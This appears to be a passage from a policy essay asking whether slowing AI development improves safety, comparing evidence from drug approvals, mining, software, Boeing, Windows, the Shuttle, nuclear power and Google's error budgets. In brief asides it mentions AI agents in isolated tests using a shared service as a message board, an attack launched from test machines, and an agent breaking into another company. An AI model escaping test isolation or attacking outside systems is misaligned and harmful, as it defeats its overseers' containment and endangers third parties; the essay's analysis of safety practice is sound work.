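The Lima refinery also shows that prevention can recover without any relief from pressure. A team there stopped the wasteful burning of butane in two weeks for $5,000, saving $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and its solution for eight years and had most of the materials on site, but believed they had no time for such work. Much of the refinery's improvement came while BP was cutting jobs and, for a time, planning to close the site. Repenning and Sterman attribute the improvement to a change in what employees thought was possible. If AI companies have many fixes of this kind waiting, setting aside two weeks for each might achieve more than a general slowdown.

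### Can enough effort prevent every accident?

The reasoning so far depends on more prevention leading to fewer accidents, which the sociologist Charles Perrow doubted for some technologies. In 1984 he argued that in complex systems with tightly connected parts, a minor fault will sometimes become a disaster because it sets off other failures in ways that nobody foresaw. The people in charge may see no warning, or one that makes no sense to them. He called these disasters "normal accidents" because they come from the way the system is built.

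On this view, a slowdown helps only if engineers use the time to simplify the system or separate its parts. Extra safeguards may add new connections. OpenAI's isolated test machines, for example, still needed the shared service that its agents used as a message board. Removing shared services, as the company did after the attack, fits Perrow's theory better than hiring more people to watch them.

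Researchers on high-reliability organisations accept that complex systems produce surprises but are more hopeful about what people can do. They study places such as aircraft carriers, where serious accidents seem rarer than the danger would suggest. They recommend that staff pay attention to small anomalies, distrust simple explanations and change their minds promptly when events don't fit their expectations. Karl Weick, a leading figure in this school, pointed out that a system's vulnerability to small events can change quickly, because it depends partly on the state of the people running it.

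The two schools are hard to test against each other because a long safe record may reflect skill or luck, and either school can explain an accident after it happens. In one story about nuclear weapons, guards mistook a bear for a Soviet saboteur during the Cuban missile crisis and nearly set off a war. Perrow's followers can point to the absurd chain of events, and the other school can point to the safe outcome. Rudolph and Repenning add that the bear arrived while soldiers were already busy preparing bombers, so the number of tasks may have mattered as well as the surprise.

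Rudolph and Repenning make a similar point about a night on an aircraft carrier when five planes were on their final approach and three of them had mechanical trouble. The crew sent the plane in the worst condition to an airfield on land, but it ran out of fuel on the way and the two pilots ejected safely. Weick and his colleague Karlene Roberts treated the night as a breakdown in the crew's usually careful coordination. Rudolph and Repenning suggest that giving up the $38 million plane may have saved the others, because it left an overloaded crew with one fewer problem.

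How far each theory applies to AI companies depends on the failure. The open internet connection at Anthropic's testing partner can be explained without a theory of complexity, but agents that combine several unknown software flaws are much closer to what Perrow had in mind. Training a model is easier to interrupt than a nuclear reaction, since a company can usually stop a run and lose only time and money. A slower schedule would make managers more willing to stop a run, which would help even if Perrow is right about everything else.

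Following the high-reliability school's advice also takes time. Staff who stop to question their assumptions resolve fewer interruptions meanwhile, and in Rudolph and Repenning's model this can push an overloaded team past its tipping point. A quick routine may be enough in some emergencies. In early observations of simulated medical crises, trainee doctors who had to name four or five symptoms and possible causes aloud often reached a better answer in under two minutes. But redesigning how test machines connect to the rest of a company takes weeks, so engineers need to do it before the next emergency.

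## Do tighter deadlines cause more failures in other fields?

Accident investigators have blamed schedule pressure for failures at NASA and Boeing, but because they investigate failures, they seldom study the rushed projects that went well. A fairer test compares similar work done under more and less pressure and counts what went wrong afterwards. Researchers have made such comparisons in drug regulation, where deadlines fall on known dates, and in mining, where world prices change the reward for working faster. Some software studies suggest that fast teams can also be reliable.

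### Medicines approved just before a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for deciding whether to approve a new medicine. Congress then let the agency charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and set deadlines in return. The deadlines became six months for the most urgently needed medicines and, from 1997, ten months for most others.

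Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the best-known study of these deadlines in 2008. They compared medicines that the FDA approved just before a deadline with medicines it approved at other times. Of the medicines approved just before a deadline, 14 percent later received a black-box warning, the FDA's strongest, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3 percent of the rest.

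The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter corrected them, added more recent data and found a smaller difference. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports new rates of 15 percent for 88 medicines approved on deadline between 1993 and 2005, and 5 percent for 226 others. In KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter conceded that "we omitted four or five of the black box warnings" but said the FDA had missed many too.

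A few warnings matter a great deal in a sample this small. If the corrected rates are simple shares, they represent about 13 medicines in the first group and 11 in the second. By a standard calculation, the true difference could then be anywhere from about 2 to 18 percentage points.

Even with better record-keeping, the comparison could also make deadlines look more harmful than they are. Reviewers may take until the last week because a medicine worries them, and such medicines would cause more problems later even if reviewers had unlimited time.

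In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used data from a longer period and covered more kinds of safety problem, including safety alerts and major label changes. In supplementary tests, they matched medicines with similar ones to make the comparison fairer. They again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that these approvals led to more safety problems. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may cause these problems by cutting short the work staff do late in a review, when they have to settle the label's warnings and the plan for managing known risks.

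FDA officials Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they cleaned the data and included those explanations, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) found that most of the easily measured facts about a review did not predict serious safety problems. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports that the facts that did not predict problems included how close to its target date the FDA had approved the medicine. The sample had just over 200 medicines, of which 11 were withdrawn and 30 received new boxed warnings. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The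 officials were also assessing their own agency's work, and Carpenter was defending his own finding.

Downing and colleagues also found the link in a different sample. They followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, according to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. Medicines approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95 percent confidence interval, 1.19 to 3.05). This estimate adjusts for some other differences between the medicines, such as whether they treated psychiatric disease.

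The same study found that medicines reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest, so a short review is not dangerous in itself. Easy cases probably finish early, while deadlines do most of their harm when reviewers still have questions as time runs out. Carpenter and colleagues make a related point with the example of a university dean who allows professors at most 30 minutes to mark an essay. The rule changes little if they normally take 15 minutes, but it may matter a lot if they normally take an hour.

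### The December rush

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoid the problem of difficult cases by looking at calendar dates instead of the end of each medicine's review period. If agencies spread their approvals evenly, about 8 percent would fall in December. In the United States the share was 15 percent between 1980 and 2016, and in a sample from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea it was 21 percent. Approvals also bunched at the ends of months. In the United States they rose in the week before Thanksgiving but not before Lunar New Year, and the reverse was true in Asian countries.

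No law explains this pattern. The agencies have different review targets, and as far as Cohen and colleagues know, none has to approve a set number of medicines a year. The FDA reports its output for a fiscal year that ends in September. The three economists conclude that reviewers like to finish pending work before a natural break.

They then counted reports of side effects. Among medicines for the same disease approved in the same year, those approved in December had about 20 percent more reports, in both the United States and the European Union. The American estimate narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and the European one is statistically stronger. Medicines approved in busier Decembers had even more reports. In the United States, when December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, the average medicine approved that month had about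 10 percent more.

Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations. December medicines were no more novel in their chemistry or in what they acted on in the body. They had also not spent unusually long under review, as would be expected if agencies had saved their hardest cases for the end of the year. To test whether companies had timed their weakest applications to arrive when reviewers would be busy, the economists worked out when the FDA should have decided each American application if it kept to its targets. Medicines approved in December had more reports than others, but medicines due for a decision in December did not.

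The main weakness is that the outcome is measured by reports of side effects. A report doesn't prove that the medicine caused the side effect, and popular medicines get more reports because more people take them. In the American data, adjusting for market size left the results much the same, but that adjustment can only be approximate.

This weakness also affects the study's most striking figure, a loss of 1,400 to 9,000 lives a year. The lower estimate starts from the 77 medicines that American and European agencies approve in an average December. A typical medicine approved in another month draws about 1,200 reports, so a 20 percent increase across the 77 gives roughly 18,500 extra reports. Of these, 7.6 percent, or about 1,400, concern deaths. The calculation assumes that hurried review caused all of these deaths, and it leaves out the patients who benefited from getting a medicine sooner.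 Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the rush does more harm than good.

December drug approvals are in some ways closer to an AI company's situation than approvals under statutory deadlines are. Nobody punishes a reviewer for approving a medicine in January instead of December. An AI company usually sets its own release dates too, and managers can come to treat them as fixed.

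Cohen and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, a "holding tank". An agency could still make its decisions in December but would review each of those approvals again in early January, before the medicine went on sale. This would delay only the medicines most likely to have had a rushed review, by a few weeks.

### When metal prices rise

Mine managers feel more pressure to produce when their metal is worth more, even though they face no review deadline. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) uses this to study accidents in American metal mines from 1983 to 2015. It matches the world prices of 16 metal commodities with the quarterly reports on staff, hours and injuries that every mine must send to the government.

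American mines have little influence on these prices. After the Soviet Union broke up, for example, Russia sold large amounts of aluminium abroad and the world price fell, for reasons unrelated to safety at American mines. The economists compared each mine with itself a year earlier, removed changes common to all metals, and looked at what happened in the quarter after a price change.

| Outcome in the next quarter | Change after a 1 percent price rise |
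|---|---|
| Workers employed | +0.23% |
| Hours worked | +0.33% |
| Injuries and illnesses | +0.14% |
| Injuries and illnesses per full-time worker | +0.15% |
| Violations of safety rules found in routine inspections | +0.13% |
| Violations that inspectors blamed on serious negligence by the mine | +0.05% |

The effect is modest for small price changes, but if the estimate holds over a wide range of prices, doubling the price would raise injuries per worker by about 11 percent.

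Injuries that are hard to hide, such as those that killed or disabled someone or kept them off work, also rose. Workers may report more injuries in good times, when they are less afraid of losing their jobs, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase. New staff explain part of it. Injuries to people with less than six months at the mine rose about three times as much as injuries to people who had been there longer, but the longer-serving workers also got hurt more often.

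The study reports more injuries per hour, but its estimates that hours rise by 0.33 percent and injuries by only 0.14 percent imply fewer. The discrepancy probably arises because many mines report no injuries in a given quarter, and some report no hours while temporarily idle. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the economists add a small amount to each figure before taking logarithms, which changes what the percentages mean. They report that other ways of handling the zeros give nearly the same result for injuries. Still, the finding that injuries increased is firmer than the finding that each hour of work became more dangerous.

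The study's most useful result for the argument about AI concerns money. A higher price has two opposite effects on safety, which the economists set out in a simple model. Managers gain more from each extra ton, so they push production and give up time for training. They also have more cash, which they can spend on safer equipment:

change in accidents = effect of more production + effect of less training − effect of better equipment

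To separate the effect of extra cash from the effect of pressure to produce, the economists looked at companies that owned mines producing different metals. Suppose a company has a gold mine and a copper mine. When the price of gold rises, the company has more money to spend on both, but a ton of copper is worth no more than before. In such cases, injury rates fell at the mine whose metal had not risen in price, so more money made mines safer when it came without a stronger reason to hurry.

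Rising demand often pays for an AI company's security staff and also makes an early release more valuable. If the evidence from mines applies to AI companies, a slowdown would help most by making speed less valuable without cutting the safety budget.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), cited by Charles and colleagues, found that companies that barely met investors' earnings expectations had higher injury rates than companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. An earnings target resembles a deadline more than a price does, because a manager who is slightly short near the end of a quarter has a strong reason to speed up. The finding is also relevant to Anthropic now that investors can trade its shares.

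*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, by Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, found that after a disaster at one mine, work at other mines in the same state became slower and safer. In the second year after the disaster, productivity at these other mines was 11 percent lower and accident rates were 18 to 80 percent lower. The study also found some evidence that they had hired more managers. The lost productivity cost about two and a half times what the economists estimated the extra safety to be worth.

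These mines became safer because a disaster nearby made accidents more expensive for them and they gave up some output to prevent accidents, not because somebody had told them to produce less. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are hard to interpret for the same reason, since an incident may have caused both the slowdown and the safety work. The coal evidence does suggest that slower production and better safety can go together when managers have a strong reason to care about accidents, and that the lost output can be large.

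### Time pressure in software

Software is the closest of these fields to the daily work of an AI company. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues reviewed 102 papers on the subject in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2020). Most of the better studies found that people under time pressure produced more per hour but did lower-quality work. The pressure usually came from misjudging how much work a project would need, so many of these deadlines were probably too short from the start.

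In an earlier experiment led by Mäntylä, 54 people checked software requirements and wrote test cases, with and without time pressure. They worked more efficiently under pressure, with no statistically significant loss in how well they did the job. But the tasks were short and well defined. Checking whether a test machine can reach the internet is a similar task, so a reasonable time limit may do no harm. An engineer looking for a way out that nobody has thought of doesn't know when the job is finished, and will probably stop when the time runs out.

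A larger body of evidence seems to contradict the idea that speed causes failures. DORA, a research programme at Google, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade and repeatedly found that those that release new versions often can also be the most stable, meaning that fewer of their releases fail and they recover faster when one does. The teams report on themselves, and good engineers may simply be better at both speed and stability. But the pattern has lasted long enough that faster work can't be less safe as a general rule.

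DORA attributes it mainly to small changes and automated tests. A hypothetical team that finishes 100 changes a month could release them all at once or five at a time. If a release of 100 fails, an engineer who keeps halving the list and retesting needs up to seven rounds to find the faulty change. With five changes, the engineer needs at most three rounds, and withdrawing the release removes five changes instead of 100.

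The team can make the 20 small releases only if each one is quick to check. If automated tests take half an hour per release, they use ten hours of computer time a month. If people need three days to check each release, 20 releases take 60 working days, and a month has only about 20. The team would need to have three times as many checkers or check less carefully.

AI-assisted coding has strained this arrangement. DORA's 2024 report estimated that a 25 percent increase in a team's use of AI was associated with a 7.2 percent fall in release stability and a 1.5 percent fall in the amount of work delivered. The report suggested that changes get larger because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code quickly. In the 2025 report, teams that used more AI delivered more work, but their releases were still less stable, apparently because they had sped up without improving their checks to match. These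 are correlations, and the teams under the most pressure may have been the first to turn to AI.

### Frequency, size and time for checking

Most of the disagreement comes from using "speed" to mean three different things: how often a team releases, how much each release changes, and how long people have to check it. The fast and stable teams in DORA's surveys release often, but each change is small and automated tests check it quickly. A reviewer approving a medicine in the last week of December has little time left to make a large, complicated decision that can't be split into smaller ones.

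AI companies do both kinds of work. Engineers can change access permissions, monitors and test machines a little at a time, and they can undo a change that goes wrong. More frequent releases could make this work safer. A new model is more like a new medicine, because training changes much of its behaviour at once. A tester who finds a fault usually can't trace it to one recent change and undo it.

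Small, frequent changes can still cause problems when checking them takes a lot of work, as Anthropic's backlog of unreviewed training environments shows. The company froze additions in April, but it could also have improved its tools so that fewer cases needed human review.

Slowing capability progress does not necessarily change all three kinds of speed, and some slowdowns could make one worse. Suppose a company that used to train a stronger model every six months now wants to advance half as fast.

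| How the company slows down | Stronger models arrive | Size of each step | Time to check each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same steps, twelve months apart | Half as often | Same | Twice as long |
| Smaller steps, still six months apart | As often | Half | Same, with less new behaviour to check |
| A six-month pause, then a model that catches up | Less often | Larger | Longer only if staff use the pause for checking |
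| A later release date, with more training in the extra months | Less often | Larger | Little changed |

The first two rows describe what advocates of a slowdown want. The evidence from medicines favours the first, since the time left for a difficult decision seems to matter. The evidence from software favours the second. A company could easily end up in one of the last two, because its researchers keep finding improvements during a pause and its managers have good reason to put them into the next model. Testers then face a bigger change than they would without the pause, perhaps with no more time to examine it.

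If a company delays a model by six weeks and announces the new date in advance, its testers may simply rush in the sixth week instead. The FDA's reviewers had months for each medicine and still approved many at the last moment. Amodei's willingness to extend Anthropic's delay gives its testers a better chance of finishing, provided someone decides beforehand which results would justify an extension.

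## Did slowing or stopping work make other industries safer?

Regulators and managers in other industries have sometimes limited or stopped work, which is closer to what AI companies did in 2026 than an FDA deadline or a change in metal prices. Five well-known cases are Boeing's 737 MAX since 2024, Windows in 2002, the Space Shuttle after its two disasters, US nuclear power after 1979, and a Google rule that halts software releases when a service has failed too often.

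The cases differ in who imposed the slowdown, whether staff and funding stayed, and what people did with the time. Most of the slowdowns also followed a disaster or an embarrassment that changed several other things at once, so it is hard to tell whether the slowdown caused any improvement.

### Boeing's production limit

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing's workers had opened it to repair rivets and closed it without putting the bolts back. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then limited Boeing to 38 of these jets a month to make the company put safety and quality ahead of speed, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. Boeing had briefly built more than 50 a month before two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

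The limit probably slowed Boeing less than it seems. Output in 2024 was well below 38 a month because of investigations and a machinists' strike that idled factories for almost eight weeks, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (2025) reports that Boeing reached the limit only in the second quarter of 2025. For more than a year, then, lifting the limit would not have raised output much. The limit may still have helped by giving managers no reason to plan a rapid increase.

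The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025, after its inspectors reviewed the production lines extensively, according to Yamat and Funk (2025). The agency said it would oversee Boeing as closely as before. Another review in May 2026 cleared the way for 47. Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, wants to increase the rate by five about every six months, and the next target is 52 in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. Gradual increases let a company find a weak point before it raises production again. In September 2026, Boeing was taking longer than planned to stabilize production at 47 because it could not make wings fast enough, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*.

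Boeing protected its suppliers during the slowdown. Ortberg kept ordering parts at the old rate and stockpiled them, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA approuve la cadence à 47 Boeing 737 MAX par mois* (2026). He expects the move to 52 aircraft a month to put more strain on suppliers, because Boeing will have used up at least some of the stock by then. But in October 2024 Boeing announced it would cut about a tenth of its own workforce.

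Fewer defects per aircraft and less *out-of-sequence work* would be good evidence of a safer factory. Out-of-sequence work means jobs that staff finish at a later stage than planned, often because a part was late or faulty. It is risky because someone may have to take apart a finished section to reach the fault, as happened with the door plug. The FAA's statements about the two increases rely on its inspectors' reviews and don't give figures for either measure. The inspectors' approval is some evidence of safety, but it can't separate the effect of a slower line from that of the inspections.

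The capacity of Renton, Boeing's main 737 plant, is a better clue to where the company's effort went. Boeing once hoped to build 57 planes a month there, but Ortberg says it can't do so with its current safety and quality processes. The company opened a fourth assembly line in another city instead of dropping the checks. It is too early to say whether the checks will last, because Boeing has debts to pay down and more than 6,200 aircraft on order, which give it good reason to want higher output.

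The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* notes that Boeing also changed its senior leadership after the accident. The FAA sought $3.1 million in fines. Either the new leadership or the fines could have improved quality regardless of the production rate.

### The Windows security halt

Microsoft's managers chose to halt Windows development in early 2002, after an embarrassing security flaw in the product. According to Microsoft, more than 11,000 Windows engineers instead spent ten weeks training, testing and searching the code for vulnerabilities. Managers had at first planned to stop for one month (Cherry 2002, *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*). Datamation's *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003* puts the cost at $200 million, or about $18,000 per engineer.

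Microsoft therefore put roughly 25,000 person-months into the halt, nearly 70 times the rough figure for Anthropic's security push in April 2026. More than 70 teams learned secure programming and then audited the parts of Windows XP and the next server version, according to eWeek's *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server*. Friendly hackers from outside the company attacked the software, and engineers improved the automatic detection of *buffer overruns*, in which data spill past the memory set aside for them and may let an attacker take control.

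Designers and testers found half of the bugs through *threat modelling*, which means thinking through how an attacker might misuse each part of a system. This needs people who know the product and have time to think, so a halt could help with it. Microsoft could afford to keep everyone on the payroll, and it accepted a delay. It had hoped to release the server version by the end of 2001, but Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) gives the eventual date as 24 April 2003. The release was already late before the halt, so security accounts for only part of the delay.

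Microsoft issued security bulletins, the simplest measure of the result, at a faster rate in 2002 than in 2001. But bulletin counts, like incident counts at AI companies, rise when people look harder. *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002) reported 48 bulletins by mid-September, against a record 60 in all of 2001. At that rate, Microsoft would have issued about 68 by the end of the year. Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list on Windows security, called 2002 "an incredibly quiet year" for the existing versions of Windows. Both accounts can be true because the bulletins also covered Microsoft's other products.

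A more useful comparison is how one flaw affected Windows versions from before and after the halt. A 2003 Microsoft bulletin rated a flaw critical on Windows 2000 and important on Windows XP. Microsoft also tested Windows Server 2003, but the bulletin gives it no severity rating, which suggests that the flaw did not affect it. A fair test would need the same comparison for every flaw found in those years.

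Worms, programs that spread from computer to computer on their own, continued to cause damage. Slammer struck Microsoft's database software in January 2003 through a flaw that the company had patched six months earlier. The halt could do little for customers who had not installed the patch. Blaster, which spread that August, is stronger evidence against the halt. It used a flaw that was also in Windows Server 2003, so the engineers had missed it during the ten weeks they spent looking for this kind of mistake.

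*eWeek's Five Years Later, Windows 2000 Looks Naïve* argues that Microsoft got the right attitude to security only with Windows XP Service Pack 2, a major update released in 2004. On that view, the ten-week halt was at best a beginning. But Microsoft did make some changes that outlasted the halt. It filled two senior security posts in early 2002 and later made threat modelling and security reviews compulsory in developing its main products. Engineers could then look for flaws in new code as they wrote it, without waiting for another halt.

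### The Space Shuttle's two long halts

NASA grounded the Shuttle for 32 months after Challenger broke apart during launch in 1986, and for almost 30 months after Columbia broke up during reentry in 2003. Engineers had clear tasks both times. After Challenger they redesigned the rocket joint that had failed, and after Columbia they worked on the fuel tank's foam insulation, a piece of which had fatally damaged the wing. NASA largely kept the workforce it needed to fly again.

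Schedule pressure had nevertheless returned by the time of the Columbia accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced it to an artificial deadline for delivering Node 2, a section of the International Space Station. A few months before the accident, a large piece of foam struck another Shuttle during launch. According to the Board, the wish to meet the deadline encouraged managers to keep flying. During Columbia's last flight, engineers who worried about a new foam strike lost the argument to managers who believed foam could not hurt the craft and wanted to stay on schedule.

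NASA had also cut the Shuttle's budget and staff heavily in the decade before the accident. Rasmussen's model of drift would predict this relapse, since the halt after Challenger gave NASA time to fix a joint but did not permanently remove the pressure to save money and time.

Managers may not notice such a relapse. Admiral Harold Gehman, who led the Columbia investigation, said every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while ordinary workers unanimously reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). An AI company that wants to know whether its old habits have come back after a pause should therefore ask its engineers, preferably letting them answer anonymously.

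NASA halted shuttle flights after the Columbia accident, and the investigation board listed 15 recommendations to carry out before the next launch. An outside panel judged that NASA had fully met 12 of them. NASA launched Discovery anyway in July 2005, and another chunk of foam came off the tank and almost hit the wing. NASA then stopped flights for another year. Even so, *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* reports that the agency delivered a revised tank to the launch site in 2006 before it had finished the tests, because it wanted to complete the space station by 2010.

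The Shuttle's record improved after each halt. NASA lost one craft in its first 25 flights, one in the next 88 and none in the last 22. Losses are so rare, however, that luck could explain the last figure. If the chance of losing a craft had stayed at its earlier average of 2 in 113, the probability of 22 safe flights in a row would have been

(111/113)²² ≈ 0.68.

NASA therefore had about a two in three chance of the same result even if the second halt had achieved nothing. The repairs may still have helped, and inspecting the heat shield in orbit, as crews did on the later flights, was a sensible precaution. But confirming the benefit from losses alone would take several hundred flights, so counting near misses such as foam strikes would be more practical.

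### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US power companies had already nearly stopped ordering new reactors, mainly because costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected. Orders did not resume for about three decades. Over the same period, existing plants became much more reliable. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that operators had about 530 unplanned shutdowns in 1985 and that the average number has since fallen nearly tenfold. Significant safety events also fell sharply, from almost 2.5 per reactor.

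Work at running nuclear plants did not slow down, although this case resembles a slowdown that made an industry safer. Companies finished many of the reactors they had already begun, so more were operating in 1990 than in 1979. The end of new orders could therefore have improved safety only indirectly.

One way is that fewer reactors were new. New plants tend to have more trouble while staff learn to run them, so the average improves as staff gain experience. This can't explain much of a ten-fold fall. Suppose a fifth of reactors in 1985 were new and the older ones never improved. The new ones would have had to shut down more than 40 times as often as the old ones for the average to fall ten-fold.

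The other way is that managers and engineers who were no longer building reactors could focus on running them. This is the kind of reallocation that advocates of an AI slowdown have in mind, and it is harder to rule out. If it mattered much, plants should have improved most at companies that had just finished or cancelled their last construction project. New federal rules should have helped plants whether or not their owners were still building.

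The rules changed a great deal. NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* credits, among other things, at least two resident inspectors at each plant and a duty to report serious events immediately. The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Power company chiefs founded it in 1979, before the presidential commission on the accident had reported, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. INPO's academy reviews and accredits training programmes for all key jobs at each plant.

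Both bodies claim credit for the same trend. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's lobby group, treats the steady improvement since the accident as proof of INPO's influence. By that reasoning, the improvement would equally prove the influence of the NRC's inspectors, or of fewer new plants. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) is more careful and lists four factors: the regulator, INPO, the companies' own safety culture and a stronger focus on the most serious risks.

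The 1990s might help to separate these causes. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that Congress attacked the stricter enforcement in that decade. If enforcement weakened while plants kept improving, federal pressure can't be the whole explanation. INPO could also have contributed, as could the financial incentive to avoid unexpected shutdowns, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Even the NRC's short history of nuclear regulation calls its conclusions about events after 1979 preliminary and tentative.

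New rules and INPO probably did more for safety than the lack of new orders, since they acted directly on the people running the plants. The lack of orders may still have helped, because operators worked with much the same reactors for decades, and what they learned about a faulty valve one year was still useful ten years later. Staff at an AI company that replaces its best model every few months get much less use out of what they learn about each one.

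### Google's error budgets

Google's rule slows work in smaller doses, and teams agree in advance on what will trigger it. A team first sets a target for how reliable its service should be. The *error budget* is the amount of failure the target allows:

error budget = 1 − target.

An uptime target of 99.9 percent allows a service to be down for 0.1 percent of the time, a budget of 43.2 minutes every 30 days. *Site Reliability Engineering (2020)* gives the example of a 99.99 percent target, which allows only 4.32 minutes over the same period.

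Suppose a service with the 99.9 percent target is down for 30 minutes on day 3 and another 20 on day 17. It has now been down for 50 minutes in the last 30 days, 6.8 more than its budget allows. The team stops releasing changes until day 33, when the first outage no longer falls within the last 30 days. If nothing else goes wrong, the halt lasts 16 days.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) allows a team at Google to keep releasing security fixes and the most urgent repairs during such a halt. The team must work on reliability if its own bug or mistake used up the error budget, but it may keep developing features if a company-wide network failure did. The chief technology officer settles any disagreement.

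The rule is based on the observation that changes cause most failures. Thurgood attributes roughly 70 percent of outages to changes, and a Google account in USENIX (2015) also attributes most outages to deploying a change. At Thurgood's rate, if all outages last equally long, a service that is down for 50 minutes a month would be down for about 15 without any changes.

Facebook had fewer incidents when employees stopped changing its systems. Maurer's *Fail at Scale* reports that incidents were much rarer at weekends, although just as many people used the site. In one six-month period, the only two weeks without incidents were Christmas week and the week when employees had to write reviews of one another. Incidents were counted from automatic alerts, so the drop wasn't simply due to absent staff failing to notice problems. These are correlations, and most of the incidents were too minor for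 users to notice. But employees stopped making changes for reasons unrelated to recent failures, which makes the comparison better than most in this field.

It is less clear whether anything stays safer after the halt. Google engineers Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) warn in *Good housekeeping for error budgets* that developers may keep writing features during a freeze and release them all afterwards. They have seen this happen when Google freezes a service over Black Friday or New Year, and they expect an unusual number of failures in the following week. In that case the freeze only postpones the failures, as a pause would at an AI company that spent it preparing the next training run.

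Hilton and colleagues therefore treat a freeze as a last resort. They suggest that a team which normally spends 5 percent of its time on reliability could agree to spend 50 percent until it is back within its target, leaving the other half for features. They also allow for a "silver bullet", which lets managers release an important feature despite a freeze in rare cases. Managers who use one must treat its use as a failure and investigate why they needed it, so that exceptions don't become routine.

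There is little direct evidence that the rule works. McCoy and Forsgren's *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (2020) surveyed 572 professionals and found that 46 percent used reliability targets. Of those, 90 percent took some action when they missed one, but that doesn't show they had fewer outages. Evernote, a note-taking service, reports in Google's *SLO Engineering Case Studies* that its developers and operations staff got on better after it adopted targets. During one difficult period they used the targets to cut potentially disruptive release windows from five to two. This is the company's own account of a method that Google had helped it adopt. Google Cloud describes a 2022 survey that linked reliability practices in general to more reliable services, though often only after early setbacks. The survey didn't isolate the effect of halting releases.

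Google could test the rule by applying it to a randomly chosen half of a large group of similar services and comparing the two halves' outages over a year. The count would have to include outages in the weeks after each freeze.

The rule only partly suits AI companies, because it assumes that some failure is acceptable. Google's *Embracing Risk* points out that users hardly notice the difference between high and extreme reliability. People would notice an agent breaking into another company, so no one could sensibly allow for three such attacks a year. A company could set a budget for lesser failures instead. If its monitors raise 1,000 alerts a month and it aims to review 99 percent of them within half an hour, ten may be late. After the eleventh, it would start no new tests until staff caught up, a pause managers would have agreed to before they had a release date to protect.

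### What the cases have in common

In a good halt, the company plausibly should keep its workforce, name the safety tasks and set conditions for restarting. The table compares the five cases on these points.

| Case | Who slowed or stopped the work | Workforce kept? | Safety tasks named? | Conditions for restarting? | Evidence of a gain | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
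| Boeing, from 2024 | The FAA; also a strike | Partly | Yes, in a quality plan | Yes, a review before each increase | Inspectors' approval | New leaders, closer inspection |
| Windows, 2002 | Microsoft | Yes | Yes | None published | At least one flaw apparently spared the new version, but Blaster's did not | Later security work |
| Shuttle, after 1986 and 2003 | NASA | Largely | Yes | Yes, but NASA flew in 2005 without meeting them all | No craft lost in the last 22 flights | Luck |
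| Nuclear power, after 1979 | Power companies stopped ordering | Yes, at running plants | Yes, in new rules | No, because nobody stopped the running plants | Unplanned shutdowns down nearly ten-fold | New rules, INPO, the cost of shutdowns |
| Google's error budgets | The team, under an agreed rule | Yes | Yes, if the team was at fault | Yes, a number | Fewer failures while changes stop, mainly from Facebook | Failures may only come later |

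The table doesn't confirm the rule. The largest measured gain came in nuclear power, where the dangerous work never stopped. Nearly every case in the table had named tasks and a retained workforce, so there are almost no cases without them for comparison. A better test would include halts that idled most of the people involved, such as the 2010 US moratorium on deepwater oil drilling.

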